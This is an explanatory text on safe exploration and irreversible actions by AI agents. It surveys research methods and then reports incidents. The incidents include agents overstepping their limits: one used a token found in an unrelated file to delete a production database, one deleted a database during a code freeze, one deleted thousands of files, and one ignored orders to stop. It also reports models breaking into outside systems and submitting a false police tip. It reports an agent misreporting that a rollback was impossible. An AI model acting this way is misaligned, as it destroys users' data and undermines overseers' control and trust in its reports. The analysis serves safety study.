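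The guarantee covers each plan separately rather than the whole expedition. The algorithm treats the rover's current square as home each time it plans, so every plan can carry the full permitted risk. If each of 100 plans had a 2% risk of no return, the rover would have only a 13% chance of completing all of them without losing its way back. Many plans will carry much less risk than the limit allows, but the limit alone doesn't protect the rover over a long mission.

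### How nearby measurements can certify an unvisited place

The Mars rover started with a map and could measure heights at a distance. An agent that can measure conditions only where it stands needs another way to judge its next step. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that safety changes gradually from place to place. Let r(s) be a measure of how safe state s is, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. If r can change by at most L per unit of distance d, then s is safe whenever the agent knows a state s′ for which

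l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of r(s′).

Suppose a robot needs ice at least 10 cm thick, and the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre. If the ice under the robot is at least 13 cm thick, allowing for measurement error, all the ice within 3 m must be thick enough. If the robot then walks 3 m and finds at least 14 cm there, it can certify the ice within 4 m of that spot. Turchetta and colleagues estimate these minimum thicknesses with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unmeasured places and gives a margin of error for each prediction.

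The SafeMDP algorithm lets the agent enter a state only if measurements certify it as safe and the agent can both reach it and return from it through safe states. The agent must be able to return because a state can be safe to occupy but impossible to leave safely, like the flat floor of a steep crater. Among the states that qualify, SafeMDP selects those where a favorable measurement would certify more states as safe, and sends the agent to the one with the greatest uncertainty.

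Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. They also prove that it can explore everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, with a finite number of measurements. Moldovan and Abbeel did not guarantee how much their agent would explore, but SafeMDP needs stronger assumptions. The agent must know where each action leads and start in a region known to be safe, and the environment must be as smooth as the model assumes.

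The researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120 m by 70 m patch of Martian terrain that included a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 for safety. Within 525 measurements, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. A version that respected the slope limit but ignored the need to return got stuck early on. Another version planned return routes but ignored the slope limit, and it attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge.

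For this test, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than those in the proof, aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. The proof's settings would have made the rover much more cautious. The researchers also had to tune the model's smoothness to make the rover both safe and useful. An agent in an unknown place couldn't do this tuning without data from somewhere else.

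SafeMDP also maps the whole safe region even if the agent only needs to reach one spot. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids this with GoOSE, an add-on for learning algorithms that ignore safety. The learning algorithm proposes a decision, and GoOSE checks it against a pessimistic set of decisions that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of decisions that might still turn out to be safe. The agent carries out proposals in the pessimistic set and rejects those outside the optimistic set. For a proposal in between, the agent takes safe measurements nearby until it can accept or reject the proposal.

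In 64 route-finding tasks on Martian terrain, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed and 13% of the exploration cost. A competing method, SEO, had less than 1% of SafeMDP's exploration cost, but it took about five times as long to compute each step and isn't guaranteed to find a path where one exists. Turchetta and colleagues used 1,000 measurements at random locations to fit the smoothness to each site. They suggest these could come from satellite images in practice, though few other environments have a satellite survey.

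Many tasks have no measure of safety as convenient as slope. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs neither such a measure nor advance knowledge of where actions lead. It counts a state as safe if the agent can be sure of getting from there to a state already known to be safe, such as stable hovering for a drone. The method assumes that similar actions from similar states have similar results. If the agent has seen where an action leads from one position, it can therefore draw a circle that must contain the result of the same action from a nearby position. If the whole circle is safe, so is the action. The guarantee is certain, not just probable, but it holds only if actions have no random effects and the researchers haven't underestimated how sharply results can change.

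Bıyık and colleagues call their smoothness assumption mild, which is probably true for a drone in open air, but it is much harder to justify for software. Two commands that differ by one character can have opposite effects, and safely reading a table is no evidence that an agent can safely delete it. Before such a method could protect the database migration, somebody would have to define a measure of distance between commands under which nearby commands have similar consequences.

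### Learning to reset

An agent can also learn the way back by practising it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to restore the starting state. This lets the agent try again without a person having to put everything back.

The reset policy is also a safety check. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, it computes Q_reset(s, a), the expected future reward if the reset policy takes over after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this number is the estimated chance that the reset will succeed. If it is below a threshold Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. As the reset policy improves, the agent can return from more places, so the forward policy can go further.

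Because a single neural network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar states, Eysenbach and colleagues usually used 20 networks to estimate Q_reset. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent with only one network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent assumes it is stuck and requests a manual reset.

In simulation, the method learned the pushing task as well as ordinary training did with half as many manual resets, though somewhat more slowly. In another task, where a simulated cheetah ran along the top of a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and reached a higher score, probably because the cheetah wasted less time at the bottom. In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. Allowing four reset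 attempts instead of one in the pushing task cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than 25%.

Halving the number of accidents is useful in a laboratory, but it doesn't help an owner who can't tolerate even one. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off the table.

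A real robot would also have to tell from its sensors whether it had restored the starting state. The kitchen robot from the earlier example could put its chopping board back where it found it and count this as a reset, even though the board was contaminated. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adds a classifier that estimates whether the agent's current state is already irreversible. When the classifier flags such a state, it is a good time to call a person.

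### Inferring irreversibility from the order of events

Anyone shown photographs of an egg, one whole and one broken, can tell which was taken first, but can't do the same with photographs of an open and a closed door. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) used this difference to estimate which actions an agent can undo. They took pairs of observations from the agent's own runs, shuffled them, and trained a neural network to predict which had come first. If the network is confident about the order, the agent has probably done something irreversible in between. The method doesn't require labeled examples or a model of physics. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, agents in the standard setting don't have a model good enough to judge reversibility.

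Grinsztajn and colleagues define the reversibility of an action, φ(s, a), as the highest chance that any policy has of returning to s after taking a. The network gives a different quantity, φ̄(s, a), which is the estimated chance that s comes later in a run than the state that followed a. They prove that

φ̄(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2,

where φ_π is the chance of return under the agent's current policy π. If φ̄ is 1%, for example, the agent has at most a 2% chance of returning if it carries on as usual.

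We learn little from this about whether the agent could return if it tried. If the agent takes every action with a probability of more than ρ in every state, φ̄ must be below ρᴷ/2 to rule out every route back within K steps. For an agent that has four actions and acts at random 10% of the time, ρ is about 2.5%, so φ̄ would have to be below about 5 in a billion to show that an action can't be reversed within five steps. No trained network is likely to be that accurate, so in practice the method depends on a threshold someone chooses, not on the proof.

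The agent's habits can also cause errors in the network's predictions. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the garage, the order is perfectly predictable even though the robot could easily go back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by relying on a policy that changes as the agent learns and stays partly random.

An agent can use estimates of reversibility in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward for transitions that look irreversible, so the agent will still make one if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-Aware Control (RAC) rejects actions that look too hard to reverse and makes the policy choose again. RAC can protect the agent from its first step onward if the network that estimates reversibility has already learned from records that include the relevant accidents.

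Grinsztajn and colleagues report that in simple simulated tasks their agents learned never to fail and caused no side effects, even without a reward for the task itself. They also report better exploration in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and can't get one back out of a corner.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) tries to improve on these estimates. It criticises the earlier approach for depending on the agent's habits, using a limited time window and a single threshold for all situations, and having no way to undo a bad step. Its algorithm replaces the network with a running average, Φ(s, a), of how often the agent returns to state s within K steps of taking action a there. It then subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the algorithm also returns the agent to the previous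 state.

In CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, this cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average score by 55%. But Sorstkins and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from putting the agent back, which is a reset. That is easy in a simulation, but at a real cliff somebody would have to catch the robot. Their count also still depends on the agent's habits. If a delivery robot has no reason to return to the depot within K steps, the method will count its departure as irreversible.

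Work on learning without resets continues, for example in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reinforcement learning.

### Good states with no way back

These methods require the agent to start with a safe region, a justified belief about how its environment behaves, or a record of earlier failures, whether its own or another agent's. Even then, it will leave some good places unvisited. For example, the robot measuring ice on the frozen lake can never safely reach thick ice that lies beyond a thin strip, and SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration doesn't cover that ice.

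The hall with two one-way doors is a harder case. An agent that requires a way back will never open either door, so it avoids the worthless room but also gives up the good one. Whether that is the better choice depends on how bad the worthless room is, which an estimate of reversibility doesn't measure.

Some tasks can't be finished without an irreversible step. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that irreversibility can be welcome, because it can remove a risk for good. In the migration, the last step is to delete the old database, and an agent that refuses to do it leaves the company with two copies of its customer records to maintain and protect. If an agent is only penalized for irreversible steps, a large enough reward for finishing will lead it to delete the database even while the payroll program still needs it, because the penalty reflects only whether the agent can undo the deletion,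 not what the company would lose. For such steps, an estimate of reversibility is more useful as a signal that the agent should first make a backup or get a person's approval.

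## What has happened when deployed agents took irreversible actions?

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The case is similar to the migration example. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company both published accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 when an agent deleted production data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

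The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for an API token, a secret string that gives a program access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the production data and its backups.

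On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that tokens can be limited to a workspace or a project, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Even a token limited to the right project might have allowed the deletion, since neither account describes a token that can manage domains but not delete data.

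### What feedback did the agent get?

Before the call, the agent had found that a credential didn't match. This was outcome feedback about the staging task and gave no evidence that deleting a volume would help. The agent received no warning about the deletion itself, and the API accepted its token without a preview or confirmation step. But the agent could have read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a read-only query would probably have shown which service was using the volume.

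Abdelwahab writes that the agent got the same response to the call that an automated deployment script would have received. The command had worked, so the response contained no error message. The mistake lay in which data the volume held, and the response didn't include that information.

The feedback first suggested that the agent's command had succeeded, when it had caused a disaster. The deletion then made the backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel, so the loss seemed permanent. It wasn't, because Railway also kept copies at another site for disaster recovery.

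### Does the agent's confession explain the deletion?

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, as did many headlines. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds."* advises readers to be skeptical of such details because they come partly from the chatbot.

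The confession isn't evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far, which by then included the command, the rules and the founder's question. Another model given the same conversation could have produced much the same confession without having deleted anything.

Other sources support parts of the reply. Railway confirms the command, and Crane says that the rules match his project's settings and Cursor's documented instructions. No log shows whether the agent "guessed," as it said. An engineer could test this by recreating the situation on disposable servers and running the agent many times, with and without a note that production uses the same volume. If the note made deletions much rarer, a false belief about the volume would be a plausible cause.

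### Were the data recovered?

Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the previous few months. This matches Crane's first post, in which he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

Later statements contradict it. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). By 29 April, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had said that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. No outsider seems to have checked, but the data were probably recovered, because Crane had publicly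 attacked Railway and had little reason to cover for it. His customers still had to work without the data for a weekend.

Neither the agent nor Crane could reverse the deletion, because they had no access to the off-site copy, but Railway could do it in half an hour. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer asked whether any backup in Railway's infrastructure could help, and an employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up their own. If that was already true in mid-April, the other customer's data may also have been recoverable. Crane's post got millions of views and the chief executive's attention, which a support request normally doesn't.

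### Other reported cases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted founder Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a blog post by danilchenko, lists it as one of four such deletions. Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion. Lemkin reported at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that it worked when he tried it. An agent's claim that an action can't be undone therefore needs checking, just as its claims of success do.

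A case from September 2026 is much less certain, because it rests on one Reddit post that no longer exists. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. When the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files as well as the roughly 7,300 it was meant to delete. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds, which leaves a person little chance to intervene.

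The agent noticed the damage and told the developer at once, but the deletion had also destroyed the project's history in Git, a system that records earlier versions of files. Git could still list the files' names but not restore their contents, and the developer had no other copy. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's own undo function covers only changes made with the agent's editing tools, not files deleted with system commands.

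In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats the claim. The broadcaster, TV4, confirms that the edit was lost and that the production company's backup system failed, but disputes the cause. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director first denied that an "independently acting AI agent" was involved, which left open whether somebody had been using an AI tool. Later the same day, TV4 blamed "the human factor" at the production company and said the cause was not AI. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concludes that no outsider can be sure yet. The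 raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

| Case | What disappeared | What survived | How well confirmed is the agent's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and its backups | Railway's off-site copy | Customer and host agree |
| Replit, July 2025 | Production database | A state the platform could roll back to | Customer and company agree |
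| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files and their stored history | Only a list of names in Git | One deleted post |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | Finished edit | Raw footage | Unnamed sources claim it, the broadcaster denies it |

Other incidents involved unauthorised access rather than lost data. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Mistakes in these tests should have had no outside consequences. This account is better confirmed than the newspaper stories because Anthropic disclosed it itself.

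Anthropic disclosed further cases in October. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on 18 July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. The police learned the truth only in October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* describes another case, in which agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The State Department didn't process them because they happened to be incomplete.

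### Undone, compensated or final

These cases differ in what anyone could do afterwards. Some actions can be undone by restoring the earlier state. Others can only be compensated for, which means a later action offsets the harm without restoring that state. Final actions can be neither undone nor adequately compensated for.

| Class | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Deleting a volume that the host keeps for 48 hours | Little more than a log entry and some lost time |
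| Can only be compensated | Charging a customer twice and refunding the second payment | The customer was short of money in the meantime |
| Final | Publishing a patient's medical record | Everyone who read it still knows |

The false tip belongs in the second class because the police can mark it as false but can't recover any hours that detectives spent on it. The lost television edit also belongs there, since the company can replace it, but doing so would take several hundred days of work. Disclosures are usually final. For example, a patient can't change a diagnosis that an agent has revealed. A password is an exception because its owner can change it, and the disclosure then does no further harm unless somebody has already used the password.

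Whether an action can be undone depends on the infrastructure as well as on the action. Until April 2026, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. An agent that had learned from the dashboard that deletions were harmless would have wrongly expected the same of the API.

An action's class can also change with time. An email can be stopped while it waits 30 seconds in an outbox. Once it has reached the customer, the sender can only send a correction, which doesn't help much if the email contained another customer's bank details.

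### How software restores a way back

Since the incident, Railway has delayed every deletion, including those made through the API. In Abdelwahab's simplified version of the program, the system sets a time to erase the volume and marks it as scheduled for removal. A customer who cancels before that time keeps the data. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a similar feature in Amazon's cloud service, where the customer chooses how long to keep deleted volumes.

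The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. A car rental firm notices missing bookings within hours, so 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS. In the migration example, the payroll program runs once a month. If the agent deletes the old database at a random time in a 30-day month, the chance that payroll runs within the next 48 hours is only 2/30, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, the data is permanently erased before anyone notices the fault. A 30-day delay would cover the whole cycle, but the company would have to pay for an extra month of storage and keep personal data for a month after it had meant to erase it.

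A delay before deletion can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent that retries after unclear feedback could easily do the same, or look for a more forceful command. A recovery option is also little safer than none if users can't work out how to use it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another customer deleted a database volume by mistake and tried to restore it within the 48 hours. The customer attached it to a service, but it was still due for deletion and its files couldn't be opened.

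Snapshots, which are copies of the data at one moment, also protect against changes that delete nothing, such as an agent overwriting every price with zero. But restoring a snapshot discards everything written since. With daily snapshots, restoring after a fault at a random time loses 12 hours of data on average. Restoring PocketOS's only accessible backup would have lost three months of data. AWS recommends its delayed deletion partly because a recovered volume still contains whatever was written after the last snapshot.

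The snapshot must also survive the action that destroys the original. Crane complained that Railway stored volume backups in the volume itself, and the developer's Git history had the same weakness. Suppose each of two copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%, but if one command can delete both, the second copy hardly reduces the risk. This old problem doesn't require an AI agent. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, including the copies in other regions. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

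A test environment needs the same separation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an agent destroyed real files during a test meant to prevent such deletions. In February 2026, a Meta researcher first tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it behaved well. In her real mailbox, it then deleted and archived hundreds of emails despite her orders to stop, according to Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

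Transactions are another long-standing protection in databases. A program groups several changes and then either commits them all or rolls them all back, and other users normally see none of them before the commit. The migration agent could copy a table inside a transaction, compare the record counts, and roll back if they differ. But a rollback only undoes changes that the database controls, so it can't recall an email the agent has sent. A transaction wouldn't have protected PocketOS's data either, because the agent removed the disk that the database was stored on.

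For work that spans several systems, programmers can define a compensating action for each step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called such a sequence a saga in 1987. If steps 1 to k have succeeded and step k + 1 fails, the program runs the compensating actions for steps k, k − 1, …, 1, in that order. In the migration, they would look like this:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Copy the tables to the new server | Delete the copies |
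| Switch the application to the new server | Copy new orders back, then switch the application to the old server |
| Delete the old database | None, unless a separate backup exists |

The second row shows why compensation is more work than undoing. Customers have placed orders on the new server since the switch, and reversing the switch would lose those orders. The last row is a reason to put the irreversible step at the end, after every dependent program has run at least once. For this company, that means waiting until the next payroll has run before the deletion.

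### Undo systems built for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an early design for a program that executes a language-model agent's commands. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the code beforehand. Their design therefore lets the person undo an action, and where no undo exists, it limits the damage the action can do, for example by restricting the agent's permissions. The paper is mainly a design proposal and offers no evidence that people notice a bad result in time.

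*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) went further and let the agents use the undo function themselves. It is a group of language-model agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. Each attempted repair is treated like a transaction. If e measures the severity of the system's faults, a repair may stand only if

e(after the repair) ≤ e(before the repair).

In *STRATUS*, the system undoes a failed repair, and the agents can try another. *STRATUS* solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmark suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The benchmarks run on test systems, so the result doesn't show how safe the method would be in a company's live service.

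The undo function works much like a simulator's reset. If undoing actions prevented nine in ten of the fatal failures in the 20-step example, the average chance of reaching a working plan with only pass-or-fail feedback would rise from 64% to about 95%.

This benefit depends on e including the faults that matter. If e counts only crashed services and slow responses, a repair that corrupts customer records without slowing anything down passes the test and is not undone. The benefit also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the undo function. Railway already had delayed deletion in its dashboard and a way to review changes before they took effect, but the PocketOS agent called an older API endpoint that had neither.

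Some companies have removed dangerous commands from their products. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces, on the vendor's behalf, that version 8 of Prisma, a tool for working with databases, has no command to reset a database. An agent therefore can't use that command as a quick fix for a failed migration, though one with the database password could still delete the tables another way. The permissions attached to an agent's password or token provide a firmer limit.

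### How common are irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands that agents issue to other software, from traffic on Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call from its context. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Around 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

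In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^50). But they probably cluster, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails while one that edits code may send none, so the true share of tasks could be well below 33%. Anthropic couldn't measure that share because it couldn't link calls from the same task.

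The sample also gives more weight to tasks with many calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of it, and a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times, which lowers the share of irreversible actions. That share may be higher for agents in sales, finance or customer service. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and the company couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

A harder problem is that the call often doesn't show whether an action can be undone. A command to delete a volume looks the same whether or not the host keeps the volume for 48 hours. Claude also couldn't see backups that existed outside the conversation, so it could have classified some recoverable actions as irreversible and some permanent ones as routine. The 0.8% figure is best taken as a rough estimate of how often Claude judged an action irreversible.

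The figure also doesn't measure harm, since most emails to customers are presumably ones the user wanted sent. Measuring harm would require knowing how often the irreversible actions were mistakes and how much damage each mistake did. Anthropic's researchers had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and most scored low, but that doesn't rule out a rare disaster, such as the loss of a company's only database.

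## Can a model of the world check an action before it is taken?

Before the migration agent deletes the old database, it could use a world model, a learned simulator, to predict what the deletion would do. Predicting a bad outcome harms nobody and doesn't require a copy of the company's servers. But the agent then acts on the prediction, so if the model is wrong, the agent can go ahead with a deletion that the check should have stopped.

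### Why an agent can't make five payments and keep the right one

Many methods improve a language model's answers by letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. If a model solves a type of maths problem in 70% of attempts, five independent attempts include a correct answer 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), and a checker can pick it out. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, point out that this doesn't work with tools that change something. If an agent made five payments at the same success rate, an average of 3.5 would be correct, most of them duplicates, and 1.5 would be wrong. The agent can execute only one command, so it has to compare the alternatives beforehand.

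Guo and colleagues train a single model both to write commands for software tools and to predict how a tool will respond to a given command. It learns to make these predictions from logs of earlier runs, which record each request, the command and the result. When a user makes a request, the model writes several candidate commands, predicts the result of each, and executes only the one it rates most likely to succeed. If every candidate looks likely to fail, it can decline the request.

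They tested this with a small model from Cohere on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether models call software functions correctly. The model succeeded on 84.3% of requests with one candidate, 87.7% with four, and 88.4% with 64. The method works because judging a command was easier for the model than writing one. At an earlier stage of training, it correctly predicted 93.6% of the time whether a command would pass, but only about 73% of its own commands passed.

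Each test was a single request, and the model had learned to predict whether the benchmark's checker would accept a command. A bank has no such checker, and its logs would record a payment to the wrong supplier as completed, so a model trained on them could learn to predict success for a wrong payment.

### Looking one step ahead

The general method is called lookahead. Suppose the migration agent has copied the data and switched the application to the new server. It first proposes a few possible next actions, such as deleting the old database at once, or disconnecting it for a month and then deleting it. The world model M predicts the state that each action a would lead to from the current state s. The agent then scores each predicted state with a function V and takes the action with the highest score:

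a* = argmax V(M(s, a)), where the maximum is over the proposed actions.

After acting once, the agent compares the prediction with what happened. Suppose it disconnected the database because the model predicted that no program would be affected, and the payroll program then reports an error. The agent can reconnect the database and correct its model. If it had deleted the database, the comparison would have come too late to help this company. Lookahead is therefore much safer when the agent can find a reversible action that tests the same prediction.

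WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for websites. A language model describes what would happen if the agent clicked on a link or button, and the agent scores these descriptions before it clicks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports that the WebDreamer project found a short description of what would change on the page about as useful for choosing the next click as a prediction of the page's full code. But the short descriptions lost accuracy fastest when the agent tried to look further ahead.

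### Generating a future or screening an action

The survey by Li and colleagues covers two main ways to build such models. A language model can make the predictions itself, after training on records of past interactions or with examples in its prompt, or it can write a program that serves as the simulator. A program applies the same rules every time and people can inspect it, but this approach works only where someone can state the rules precisely. A model can predict either the whole next state or just what changes. Predicting only the changes makes sense for web pages, where a click may alter a few elements of a long page.

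How an agent uses the model also matters when its mistakes can't be undone. It can predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the starting point for the next, or it can predict the result of a single proposed action and reject the action if that result looks harmful. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted single steps in text environments such as ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 50-step prediction would be correct throughout only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). Screening one action takes only one prediction, but that prediction may not extend far enough to show the harm. For example, everything still works one step after the old database is deleted, but the payroll program fails three weeks later.

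### What prediction achieved in the simulated kitchen

The best evidence that prediction prevents irreversible mistakes comes from SIMMER, the kitchen benchmark in which feedback after every step did not reduce latent failures. Lu and colleagues also tried a prompt they call counterfactual foresight. Before committing to each action, the model predicts how the action will change the kitchen, checks for impossible steps and hazards, and revises the action if it finds any. The model does this while it writes the plan, without feedback from the simulator.

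In one recipe, GPT-5.4 originally handled raw bacon, then touched the bread with unwashed hands, and left the stove on. With foresight, it prepared the bread and parmesan first, cooked the bacon afterwards, and switched off the stove before serving. Across all 100 recipes, the share of its plans without errors rose from 13% to 54%.

Lu and colleagues report that foresight reduced latent failures by up to 72% and irreversible ones by up to 75%. Both figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, whose latent failures per plan fell from 1.06 to 0.30 and irreversible failures per plan from 1.03 to 0.26. The number of plans with at least one irreversible failure is more informative, because a second such failure hardly makes a plan worse if the first has already, for example, made guests ill. The table also includes a simpler remedy, in which the model writes the whole plan, reviews it once against a checklist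 and corrects it.

| Model | No remedy | One review of the finished plan | Foresight before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 34 | 39 | 37 |

*Plans with at least one irreversible failure, out of 100*

Foresight cut this number by about 40% for the two strongest models and did much less for the others. For those two, the single review worked just as well against irreversible failures. Foresight was clearly better only at preventing impossible actions, which an agent in a real kitchen would discover immediately anyway.

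Lu and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state alone left latent failures about the same, at 1.13 per plan compared with 1.11 originally. Checking for hazards alone reduced them to 0.55, and doing both reduced them to 0.34. A model can record that the chopping board touched raw chicken and still not recognise this as a hazard. Recognising hazards is easier in a kitchen than on a company's servers. A model can learn what raw chicken does to a chopping board from many recipes and hygiene guides, but the migration agent could not learn from any public text that this company's payroll program reads the old database.

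### Plans that worked only inside the model

In the kitchen, nothing happens unless the agent acts, but a company's servers also change because of customers, engineers and other programs. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) tests world models in this harder setting with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time, so each player's result depends heavily on orders they haven't seen.

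The agent played from 500 starting positions against six opponents, all controlled by the same program, DipNet. A game counted as a success if the agent finished ten phases with at least as many supply centres as it had at the start. The agent played each game once in the real game engine and once inside a language model that predicted every new board. Ni and colleagues then took the orders from the imagined game and replayed them in the engine. When the agent played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65% of games. The other results were:

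| World model | Did it know the other players' orders? | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | No | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | Yes | 55.6% | 50.6% |

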